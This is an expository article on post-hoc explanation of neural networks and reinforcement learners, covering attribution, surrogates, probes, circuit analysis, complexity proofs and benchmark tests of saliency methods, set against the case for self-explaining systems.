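# Post-hoc explanation of deep networks and reinforcement learners: its costs, and the case for systems that explain themselves

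## What post-hoc explanation is and where its costs arise

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an AI system's behaviour that someone works out after training, by studying a system that wasn't designed to be understood. Most such systems are deep neural networks, including those that control reinforcement learners, which are agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Post-hoc explanation has a large research literature but, by some accounts, few users. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, attributes much of this lack of use to costs that most methods carry and developers have been unwilling to accept. It argues that training systems to describe themselves would be better.

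### A classifier and a game-playing agent

A neural network turns an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results on. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The values computed between input and output, called activations, differ from one input to the next.

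A classifier might output +1 if a photograph contains a robin and −1 if it does not. To build it, developers collect photographs labelled with the right answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a robin. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

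A reinforcement learner learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a reward (a number) and the next observation. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied agents that play Atari video games such as Pong and Breakout, and the design is typical enough to serve as an example. At each step the agent receives one frame as a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels. Four layers pick out visual patterns, and a fifth holds a memory of 256 values that carries information from frame to frame. The network outputs a probability for each available action and an estimate of the reward still to come, called the value. The layer sizes imply about 1.1 million weights,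 which is tiny by present standards but still far too many for a person to read.

At time t, the agent has an observation xₜ and a memory mₜ. It updates its memory by mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, mₜ) and draws its action from a policy πₜ = h(mₜ). Training determines the functions f and h, and explaining the agent means saying something true and intelligible about them.

### Explanation after training, and the alternatives

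Surveys define "post-hoc" slightly differently. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as creating an additional model to explain an existing one. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts any explanation that comes after the learning phase, whether or not the policy is itself readable. The wider sense is more useful because it also covers work that examines a network's internals directly.

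One alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model simple enough to read, such as a decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions, where anyone can follow the path from input to answer. Another is a self-explaining system, which Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, defines as one that outputs both a decision and an explanation of it. Such a system can be as large and opaque inside as any other network. Its developers trained it to produce explanations, but whether they are true remains to be shown.

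Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the classifier output +1 for this photograph, while a global explanation covers the whole system, such as how the classifier recognises robins. For an agent, an explanation can also cover a sequence of actions that makes sense only as a whole. Researchers have mostly overlooked this third kind. Saulières's review of more than 250 papers found 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences.

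### Four families of method

Attribution takes a trained network and an input, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores can be drawn as a heat map, called a saliency map. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which is quick but requires access to the weights. Perturbation methods hide part of the image, run the network again and record the change. If the image shows a robin on a branch, hiding the robin should lower the classifier's output, but hiding the branch should not. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small patch of the frame and score it by S = ½‖u − u′‖², where u and u′ are the agent's lists of raw action scores before and after the blur. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 extra runs per frame, so they score one point in each five-by-five block, which takes 256. The scores also depend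 on how the patch is hidden, because a plain grey square adds edges of its own and might even make a classifier more confident that the image shows something grey, such as an elephant.

A surrogate is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that a researcher trains to imitate the opaque one. In its basic form, it requires only a large record of the network's inputs and outputs. For an agent, the researcher logs many situations together with the action the agent took in each, and fits a tree that predicts the action. VIPER, one such method, favours situations in which the worst available action would lose the most reward. LIME explains a single decision by making altered copies of one input and fitting a simple linear model to the outputs. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe this method as needing little computation but strictly local.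 A person can read a surrogate provided that its inputs are meaningful, so a tree over raw pixels would not help. Milani and colleagues caution that the surrogate learned only from situations in the record and may fail in new ones, and that it only approximates the original policy.

A probe, or decoder, is a small model that reads a specified piece of information from a network's internal values. To find out whether the Pong agent keeps track of the ball's direction, a researcher would collect many frames, label each one "up" or "down", record the agent's memory at each, and train the probe to predict the label from the memory. If the probe succeeds on new frames, the memory contains that information. A probe's accuracy can be measured, but it needs access to internal values and a set of labelled examples for every concept. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the labelling can take substantial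 human effort, and a probe can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for. It also detects only correlation, so the ball's direction may be readable from the memory even if the policy doesn't use it.

Circuit analysis, the core of the field called mechanistic interpretability, is an attempt to recover the network's computation itself. A researcher picks a task that the network can do and assembles inputs for it, usually in pairs that differ in one respect. The researcher then treats the network as a graph of components and finds those that matter, typically by copying a component's activation from one run into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Single neurons make poor components because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the internal values as a few active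 features out of a large dictionary. The slow part is working out what each component does. The researcher makes a guess, designs an experiment to test it, and repeats the cycle until the experiments support the account. The method needs full access to the network and a skilled researcher. It produces a circuit, which is a small part of the network with a description of what each piece computes.

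### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

An agent's actions affect what it observes later, whereas a classifier's answer for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason why reinforcement learning is often the harder kind of learning. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that the agent generates its own training examples, so successive examples depend on one another and learning may cycle or get stuck at a mediocre solution. This also causes a problem for explanation, because a log of play contains only the situations that the agent's own policy led to. A surrogate that makes one different move may reach a situation that the log doesn't contain.

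Memory makes an agent harder to explain. A still frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the agent has to combine frames, and the same frame may call for different actions depending on what came before. The blurring method alters only the current frame, not the agent's memory of earlier ones. The memory also can't be drawn as a heat map, because its 256 values have no spatial arrangement. Greydanus and colleagues suspect that understanding it will take very different tools.

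Delayed reward also makes actions hard to explain. *A View on Deep Reinforcement Learning in System Optimization* (2019) notes that an agent may accept a low reward now for a higher total later. The Atari agents discount future reward by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a point that arrives a hundred steps from now still counts for about 37 per cent of a point today. The reason for a move can therefore be a future event that the current frame does not show. Some methods explain actions through reward instead. The designer splits the reward into named parts, such as points scored and damage taken, and the expected return of action a in situation s becomes a sum over those parts, Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a). A reader can then see which part favoured the action. But in the version that Milani and colleagues describe, the designer makes the split before the agent starts learning, so strictly speaking the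 method is not post-hoc.

### Five demands on an explanation method

Roy and colleagues ask five things of any explanation method. It should be grounded, using terms that mean something to people outside the system. It should be flexible, producing explanations in various forms (labels, graphs, sentences) and for various kinds of network. It should be minimally interfering, affecting how the system trains and runs as little as possible, because developers will rarely adopt anything that hurts performance. It should be scalable, so that applying it to a larger network is straightforward. And it should be faithful, accurately describing what happens in the system.

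They distinguish two grades of faithfulness. Suppose that a decoder attached to the Pong agent reports that the ball is heading for the top of the screen. The report has correlational faithfulness to the degree that the agent behaves as if this were true, for example by moving its paddle up. It has causal faithfulness if overwriting it with "bottom" makes the paddle go down instead. An ordinary decoder's report cannot be causally faithful, because nothing in the agent reads it. Overwriting a heat map would not affect the agent either, so the equivalent test for most post-hoc methods is to change the input or internal value that the explanation picks out and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Matching outputs does not establish a mechanism because, as Elton observes, many models can fit the same data equally well and work quite differently inside.

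Roy and colleagues find that every existing family of methods falls short of these standards. Attribution does not interfere with the system and is easy to automate, but it locks the user into one form of explanation, which is open to interpretation, and some versions have proved unfaithful. They do not assess surrogates as a separate family. They discuss LIME under attribution, as a method that aims at faithfulness but is local and hard to scale. Decoders meet every standard except faithfulness, and analyses of behaviour from outside share this weakness. Circuit analysis does not interfere with the system and at its best describes the real causal process, but it takes "many human hours", often for a handful of neurons or circuits in a single network, and the results are hard to put into a vocabulary of the user's choosing. They also consider building readable intermediate steps into the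 network, which makes explanations grounded and faithful but interferes with the system.

These judgements rest on earlier literature and come from people proposing a rival method, an agent trained to report its own beliefs. They give no figure for the "many human hours". But specialists in circuit analysis say much the same about their own field. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the work as laborious and dependent on careful analysis by a human specialist, though it doesn't give a number of hours either.

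### Four kinds of cost

Computation covers extra runs of the network and training surrogates, probes and sparse autoencoders. Skilled labour is the time of people who can form and test hypotheses about a network's internals, or interpret a saliency map without reading too much into it. Data and access include labels for training a probe, paired inputs for finding a circuit, and the right to inspect weights and internal values. Firms that rent a model over the internet usually lack that right. The remaining cost is checking that the explanation is true. Sharkey and colleagues attribute the field's weak record of validation to the time and mental effort it takes, and *Unboxing the Black Box* finds no accepted measure of faithfulness.

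Reducing the work in one of these categories can increase it in another. A saliency map is easy to produce but may take a lot of work to verify. Automatic circuit search replaces hours of labour with computation, but the faster versions rely on approximations that someone then has to test. Self-explaining systems require most of their extra work during training, when they need labels that supply the vocabulary for their explanations. They may also perform somewhat worse, and their explanations still need to be checked afterwards.

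Critics of post-hoc explanation claim that it takes so much computation, skilled labour and checking that most developers go without it, and they recommend training systems that explain themselves. The claim could be wrong even if most developers do go without, since they might have other reasons, such as that no customer or regulator asks for an explanation. The recommendation does not follow just because post-hoc explanation takes a lot of resources. A self-explaining system would also have to need fewer resources, or give more faithful explanations for the same resources.

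## Proofs about what explanations cost to compute and what they can settle

Better tools may reduce some difficulties of post-hoc explanation but not others. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can help to distinguish them. It requires an exact definition of what an explanation must establish, and the results can change greatly with that definition. Other proofs concern what even a perfectly computed explanation leaves undecided.

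### A worked example

Suppose that a lender's system has three yes-or-no inputs and approves a loan when

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

equals 1. Here x₁ means that the applicant has an income, x₂ a guarantor and x₃ a deposit. An applicant with all three, the input (1,1,1), gets the loan and asks why.

One kind of answer gives each input a score called its Shapley value, computed with a formula that game theorists devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts with every input absent, which here means set to 0, and adds the inputs one at a time. It credits each input with the resulting change in the output and averages that credit over all possible orders, of which there are six here. If the income comes first, the output stays 0 until the guarantor or the deposit is added, and that input gets the credit. This happens in two orders, one for each. In the other four,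 adding the income changes the output to 1. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for x₁, 1/6 for x₂ and 1/6 for x₃. They add up to 1, the difference between f(1,1,1) and f(0,0,0), a property called completeness.

Another kind of answer is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose present values guarantee the output whatever values the other inputs take. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) defines this and several other notions for yes-or-no classifiers. The smallest sufficient reasons here are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Unlike the Shapley values, they show that the guarantor and the deposit can substitute for each other, but they don't give a single ranking of the inputs.

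The obvious way to compute Shapley values is to evaluate the system on every combination of present and absent inputs. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ combinations. At a millisecond per evaluation, 30 inputs take about 12 days and 40 take about 35 years. For the 6,400 pixels of a Pong frame, the number of combinations has 1,927 digits. Whether a method can avoid this enumeration depends on the kind of model.

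### Classes of hard questions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually treat this as the boundary of what is feasible. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Could changing at most three inputs reverse this decision?" is in NP because running the model once is enough to check any proposed set of changes. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

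Some questions are probably harder still. For problems in the class coNP, a "no" answer has easily checked evidence. When the model is a network, "Does this set of inputs guarantee the decision?" is in coNP, since one counterexample proves the answer is "no", but confirming a "yes" may mean ruling out every possible counterexample. "Is there a set of at most k inputs that guarantees the decision?" adds a search to that check, which puts it in the class Σ₂ᵖ, where even a correct proposal can be hard to confirm. Problems in the class #P involve counting, such as finding how many of the possible inputs the model accepts.

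### Questions about a model's inputs

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used these classes to test the common belief that some models are easier to explain than others. They compared decision diagrams (a family that includes decision trees), linear models and multilayer networks, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Each question in the comparison concerns one decision by a trained model.

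| Question | Answer for the loan example | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k inputs change the output? | Yes for k = 1: remove x₁ | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Yes for {x₁, x₂} | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | Yes for k = 2, no for k = 1 | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
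| With some inputs fixed, how many completions does the model accept? | 3 of 4 when x₁ = 1 | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The loan system is a linear model, since f = 1 exactly when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3. The third question is easy for such models because the weights rank the inputs. We can take the k inputs with the largest weights and check whether they reach the threshold when all the others are 0. With k = 2 this gives 2 + 1 = 3, which just meets the threshold. A multilayer network has no such ranking, because the effect of one input can depend on all the others. Its units can also act as logical gates. A unit that computes 1 − x is a NOT, and one that adds up n inputs, subtracts n − 1 and replaces negative results with 0 is an AND. A network can therefore encode any logical formula, so questions about networks can be as hard as questions about formulas.

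The results mostly support the common belief, but not for every question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people often recommend because anyone can read them. Neither decision diagrams nor linear models come out ahead of the other overall. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds both easier than multilayer networks for another question, which is how much of the input could change without changing the decision. (In the loan example, the applicant would have succeeded even if she had lacked a guarantor.)

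If a polynomial-time method could turn every network into a surrogate decision diagram with exactly the same behaviour, we could use it to answer the first question in the table for networks, and so to solve every problem in NP, in polynomial time. It is therefore very unlikely that every network has an exact, readable surrogate that can be computed quickly, although a particular network may have one.

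Depth may also matter. Under a further unproved assumption about complexity classes, Barceló and colleagues show that the first question is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that the weights have limited precision. They do not claim to define what people find understandable. Searching for sufficient reasons is quick in a linear model with ten thousand inputs, but a sufficient reason with four thousand inputs would be too long to help anyone.

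A sufficient reason must hold for every way of filling in the remaining inputs, including combinations that never occur in practice. A natural alternative is to consider only realistic combinations. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that if a multilayer network is used to determine which inputs are realistic, the difficulty of computing the explanation depends mainly on that network, even when the model being explained is simple.

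Another way to relax the problem is to look for a set of inputs that makes the decision likely instead of certain. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) defines a set as δ-relevant if fixing it, and choosing all other inputs by fair coin tosses, preserves the output with probability at least δ. In the loan example, x₁ alone preserves approval with probability 3/4, so for δ = 0.75 a single input is enough. Relaxing the requirement doesn't make the problem easier in general. For any δ of at least 1/2 and below 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is complete for a class called NP^PP, which combines a search over sets with an exact comparison of probabilities.

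Comparing the probabilities is the less serious difficulty. Sampling can estimate a probability quickly, and it fails to settle the comparison only when the true value is very close to δ. The search for a small set remains hard even if such borderline cases don't matter. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for d inputs and any α above 0. With 6,400 inputs and α = 0.1, that factor is about 2,700, so even a guarantee within it would be of little use. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proposes avoiding the search by training a network to supply short sufficient reasons itself.

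These results extend to reinforcement learners, at least as lower bounds. A policy that picks one of two actions from a single observation is a classifier, so explaining its choice is as hard as explaining a classifier's. Explaining a sequence of actions is no easier in general, because a single action is a sequence of length one. Longer sequences also have more inputs. A hundred frames of Pong, for example, contain 640,000 pixels.

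### Shapley values and the meaning of "absent"

The example treated an absent input as 0. SHAP, a popular attribution method based on Shapley values, instead averages over the values that the absent inputs might have taken, according to some probability distribution. The score of input X is

SHAP(X) = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {X}) − v(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders π, P is the set of inputs that come before X in the order, and v(P) is the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in P. If each absent input in the loan example is a fair coin toss, the scores become 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. They now add up to 5/8, because a random applicant already has a 3/8 chance of approval. The model and the applicant are the same as before, and only the meaning of "absent" has changed.

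The choice of distribution also determines how hard the scores are to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, when the inputs are independent, computing the scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average. Conversely, each score can be recovered by repeatedly calculating the average under altered probabilities. The computation is feasible for linear regression and decision trees, but #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with the common S-shaped activation function. Logistic regression differs from linear regression only in passing its result through that S-shaped function.

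Real inputs are rarely independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing these scores becomes intractable, even for trivial classifiers, under one of the simplest distributions that allow dependence (naive Bayes, in which the inputs are related only through one hidden cause). It is also #P-hard when the distribution is just the examples in a dataset. So unless standard complexity assumptions are false, an earlier, well-known algorithm for decision trees cannot be corrected to compute the scores exactly in polynomial time.

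### Questions about circuits

The results so far treat the model as a function from inputs to outputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines the internal parts of multilayer networks. A set of neurons is a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output when all the other neurons are switched off. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons exists is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one given input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input. The problem remains hard when the search is restricted to shallow networks, and also when an approximate answer is accepted, under any of the five notions of approximation the paper considers.

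Their other results cover several tests that researchers use. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is NP-complete for a single input. So is finding a small set of activations that, when copied from one run into others, makes them produce the first run's output. Finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another is easy, but it doesn't establish that the network uses them.

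A quasi-minimal circuit, which is a less demanding kind, is also easy to find. It works and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would break it, but it may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. The full network works and the empty one does not, so if we removed the neurons one by one in any order, at some point removing a single neuron would break it. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million neurons.

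This may explain why automatic circuit search gives mixed results. One such method, ACDC, removes components one at a time whenever the effect on behaviour is small enough. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They expect such circuits to include unnecessary parts and to fail on inputs outside the test set, and both problems appear in practice.

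### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness proof shows that no fast method works for every model in a class, assuming that the complexity classes involved really are different. It doesn't show that any particular network is hard to explain. Trained networks may have regularities that make them easier, and Barceló and colleagues list their reliance on worst-case analysis as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues allow the same possibility but think that the evidence so far is against it. That evidence consists mainly of failures of existing search methods, which might be due to the methods themselves. When local circuit questions are NP-complete, researchers can translate them into logical satisfiability problems, for which good solvers exist.

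Sampling often loses little accuracy. A Shapley value can be estimated by averaging an input's credit over random orders. In the loan example, x₁ gets a credit of 0 or 1 in each order, so the standard error is about 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000. For a model with 40 inputs, 10,000 orders take 410,000 evaluations, or about seven minutes at a millisecond each, while enumeration would take 35 years. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, the standard error of each score after those 10,000 orders is at most 0.01.

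That may not be accurate enough when there are thousands of inputs. If 6,400 pixels share a total credit of 1, the average score is about 0.00016. Suppose again that each order credits a pixel with 0 or 1. After 10,000 orders, the standard error of an average pixel's score is about 0.00013, nearly as large as the score. Reducing that error to a tenth of the score would take about 640,000 orders and 47 days of evaluations. In practice, people divide an image into a few dozen regions and score those, which is much faster but gives a coarser answer.

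Sampling is also poor at finding rare exceptions. Suppose a set of inputs gives the same decision in all but one of 2⁴⁰ completions. Ten thousand random completions would have about a one in a hundred million chance of including the exception. Missing it is harmless if the explanation is meant to describe ordinary cases, but not if an adversary can choose the input. In a related result, Barceló and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time method can count the accepted completions of a linear model with a guaranteed small relative error, but that under standard assumptions no such method exists for multilayer networks.

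In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) measured how much extra computation a guarantee requires. They searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks by removing components one at a time. One version of the search checked each removal on sampled inputs. The other used a program that proves properties of networks to confirm that the circuit stayed within a fixed tolerance of the full network for every input in a small neighbourhood of the chosen images.

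| Dataset | Time with sampling | Sampled circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | 0.23 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

By construction, all the circuits found with proof held, and they were only slightly larger than the others. The proof made the search thousands of times slower, but running times are still modest for networks of this size. The method depends on verification programs that, as Hadad and colleagues acknowledge, cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. The guarantee also covers only small changes to particular images, so it does not show that a circuit would work on a new photograph.

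### What exact scores cannot settle

More computation would remove sampling error, but even perfect scores could not answer some questions. For an applicant with all three inputs, and with absent inputs set to 0, a second system that outputs (4x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/6 has the same Shapley values as the loan system: 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. If she loses her guarantor, the loan system's output stays at 1, while the second system's falls to 5/6. Someone who has only the scores therefore cannot tell whether losing the guarantor would change the output.

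Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, which allows a model that is a sum of one-input functions to be scored one input at a time. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one. If the class of possible models is also moderately rich, as neural networks are, the scores from such methods can be no better than random guessing for deciding how the model would respond to a change in an input.

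A model with one input, the applicant's income, illustrates the idea. The reference point is an income of zero, where the output is 0. In model A, the output rises steadily to 1 at her actual income and goes on rising. In model B, it overshoots 1 at a slightly lower income and is falling as it passes through 1 at hers. Completeness requires the score to be 1 in both cases. Suppose a user has to tell from the score whether a small rise in income would increase the output. The correct answer is yes for A and no for B. Any rule the user follows will answer "yes" to a score of 1 with some probability p, so it is right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities always sum to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin. A network can easily produce bends like the one in B, and linearity extends the argument to many inputs.

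The scores still correctly divide up the difference between the output and its reference value, but they don't measure the effect of a small change. The theorem doesn't show how often trained networks behave like model B, so how well attribution methods do on real networks has to be determined by experiment. It also assumes that the user has only the scores. Anyone who can run the model can raise the income slightly and look at the result, which takes one extra evaluation. For a user with a specific question, testing the model directly may be quicker and more reliable than attribution.

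### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuit analysis might seem to avoid this problem, since it examines the mechanism itself. But a network can contain more than one circuit that passes the usual tests. Hadad and colleagues give a small example with two yes-or-no inputs and six components, whose outputs are

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂, and 0.

The symbol ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". Combining all six components with ⊕ gives x₂, because the duplicates cancel. The first component alone also gives x₂. So do the second and fourth together, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. These two circuits share no components, and the first passes x₂ straight through while the second reconstructs it from two signals. They are two of five circuits that match the full network on every input and contain nothing superfluous.

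The full network relies on more than the smallest one, so the smallest isn't clearly the right choice. Switching off any one of the first five components and leaving the rest on makes the network's output wrong for some input, so an experimenter who tests components this way would conclude that all five matter.

Similar ambiguity appears in networks that have learned from data. Researchers trained some very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation of them. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. They also tested algorithms by overwriting internal values and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Several algorithms passed perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of the same network. Researchers can't list every candidate for large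 language models, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that the possibility that one behaviour may have several distinct circuits is perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one method finds markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Any circuit that reliably predicts the network's behaviour, or can be used to change it reliably, is good enough for those purposes. But someone may want to claim that the network reached its answer in one way and not another, for example that it did not use an applicant's ethnicity. They then have to find a circuit that doesn't use ethnicity and also rule out the other circuits, which adds to the work of checking.

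### Whether networks have short explanations at all

Elton's more basic objection is that a deep network may have no short, accurate explanation. Deep networks can memorise photographs with random labels. As a network's capacity increases, its error on new examples often falls, rises, and falls again, a pattern called double descent. Elton takes this as evidence that large networks work by interpolation, meaning that they pass through the training examples and fill in the gaps between neighbours without extracting a general rule. A network trained on noisy points along a parabola, for example, might fit each stretch of the curve without representing that y is proportional to x². If so, any neat rule offered to explain the network would be a "just-so" story.

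He gives an example from his own work on medical scans. Radiologists identify the first lumbar vertebra by finding the last vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one down. His group's networks could locate the vertebra too, but they were brittle, and he suspects they relied on something cruder, such as a bright object just above the kidneys.

The argument has weak steps. A network that can memorise random labels when there is no pattern to learn does not necessarily memorise when there is one. Double descent also doesn't distinguish models that are hard to explain from models that are easy. Elton himself notes that theorists derived it in 1990 for the single-layer perceptron, a linear model in the class for which Barceló and colleagues found most explanations easy to compute. Wilson (2025) makes a similar case in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, pointing out that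 simple linear models show double descent too and that a very flexible model can still be biased towards simple solutions. A polynomial of very high order, trained with a penalty on its higher-order terms, can fit pure noise but will fit a simple curve when the data follow one.

A small network analysed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is also a direct counterexample to the claim that networks never learn rules. It was trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so that the count returns to 0 after 112. Training covered only some of the 12,769 possible pairs, but the network learned to answer the rest. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that it represents a and b as angles and scores each candidate answer c by adding up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few whole numbers k. Every term reaches its maximum when c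 is the right answer, so the method is a general rule, and it is much shorter than a table of answers.

Unlike modular addition, however, recognising a vertebra may have no exact rule. Elton's claim is mainly about networks trained on complex real-world data, which he expects to be messy because the data are. The counterexample does not refute this weaker claim, but even if the claim is true, it counts mostly against global explanations. If a system interpolates between neighbouring examples, the few training examples that determined a single decision can still be a short explanation of it.

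## Tests of explanation methods on networks with known answers

Researchers can measure how often explanation methods mislead people only if they know the correct explanation, and for an ordinary network nobody does. If a saliency map for a photograph of a wolf highlights the snow in the background, the map may be wrong, or the network may really recognise wolves by the snow.

To test an explanation method, researchers build networks about which they already know at least one fact. For example, they might plant a shortcut by pasting a hospital's tag onto every X-ray of one class and training a classifier on the result. They can confirm that the classifier relies on the tag without an explanation method, by adding the tag to other X-rays and counting how many predictions change. Then they check whether the explanation method reveals the tag. They also need to run the method on a network that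 ignores the tag, where highlighting it would be a false alarm, and to compare the method with random guessing and a simple image filter. A method that does no better than these gives no information about the network.

### Randomising weights and labels

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps for this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels with over 95% accuracy, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

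Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed both on its own and when combined with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods barely changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a network. People see an outline of the bird in a photograph as a good explanation because they would look at the bird too.

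The Integrated Gradients map still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of its scores became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. A reader who looked only at the size of the scores could easily mistake the randomized network's map for a real explanation.

Failing the test is weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed, because later work has questioned the test itself. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the images. It uses pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with a label that depends on only one of them. On these, Guided Backpropagation highlights the right object and passes, because its maps differ from those of a random network. An ordinary photograph often has one object in the middle, so a good map and an edge detector's output may look alike.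 *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) also criticises randomising from the output layer down. Passing is not strong evidence for a method either, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

### Removing pixels and retraining

One way to check a saliency map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see whether accuracy falls, but accuracy can also fall because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the first network's unfamiliarity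 with such images, not from lost information.

Their test, remove-and-retrain, allows for this. For each attribution method, they removed the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall sharply. They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of which carried information. Without retraining, a deliberately reversed ranking looked good because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs had been removed, at which point all 12 uninformative inputs were gone.

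Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal on three collections of photographs. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, takes about 15 times as much computation but did no better than a single map, and for gradients and Integrated Gradients it did worse. The same 15 maps beat the random ranking by a wide margin when they were combined differently, either by squaring the scores before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared) or by taking their variance (VarGrad).

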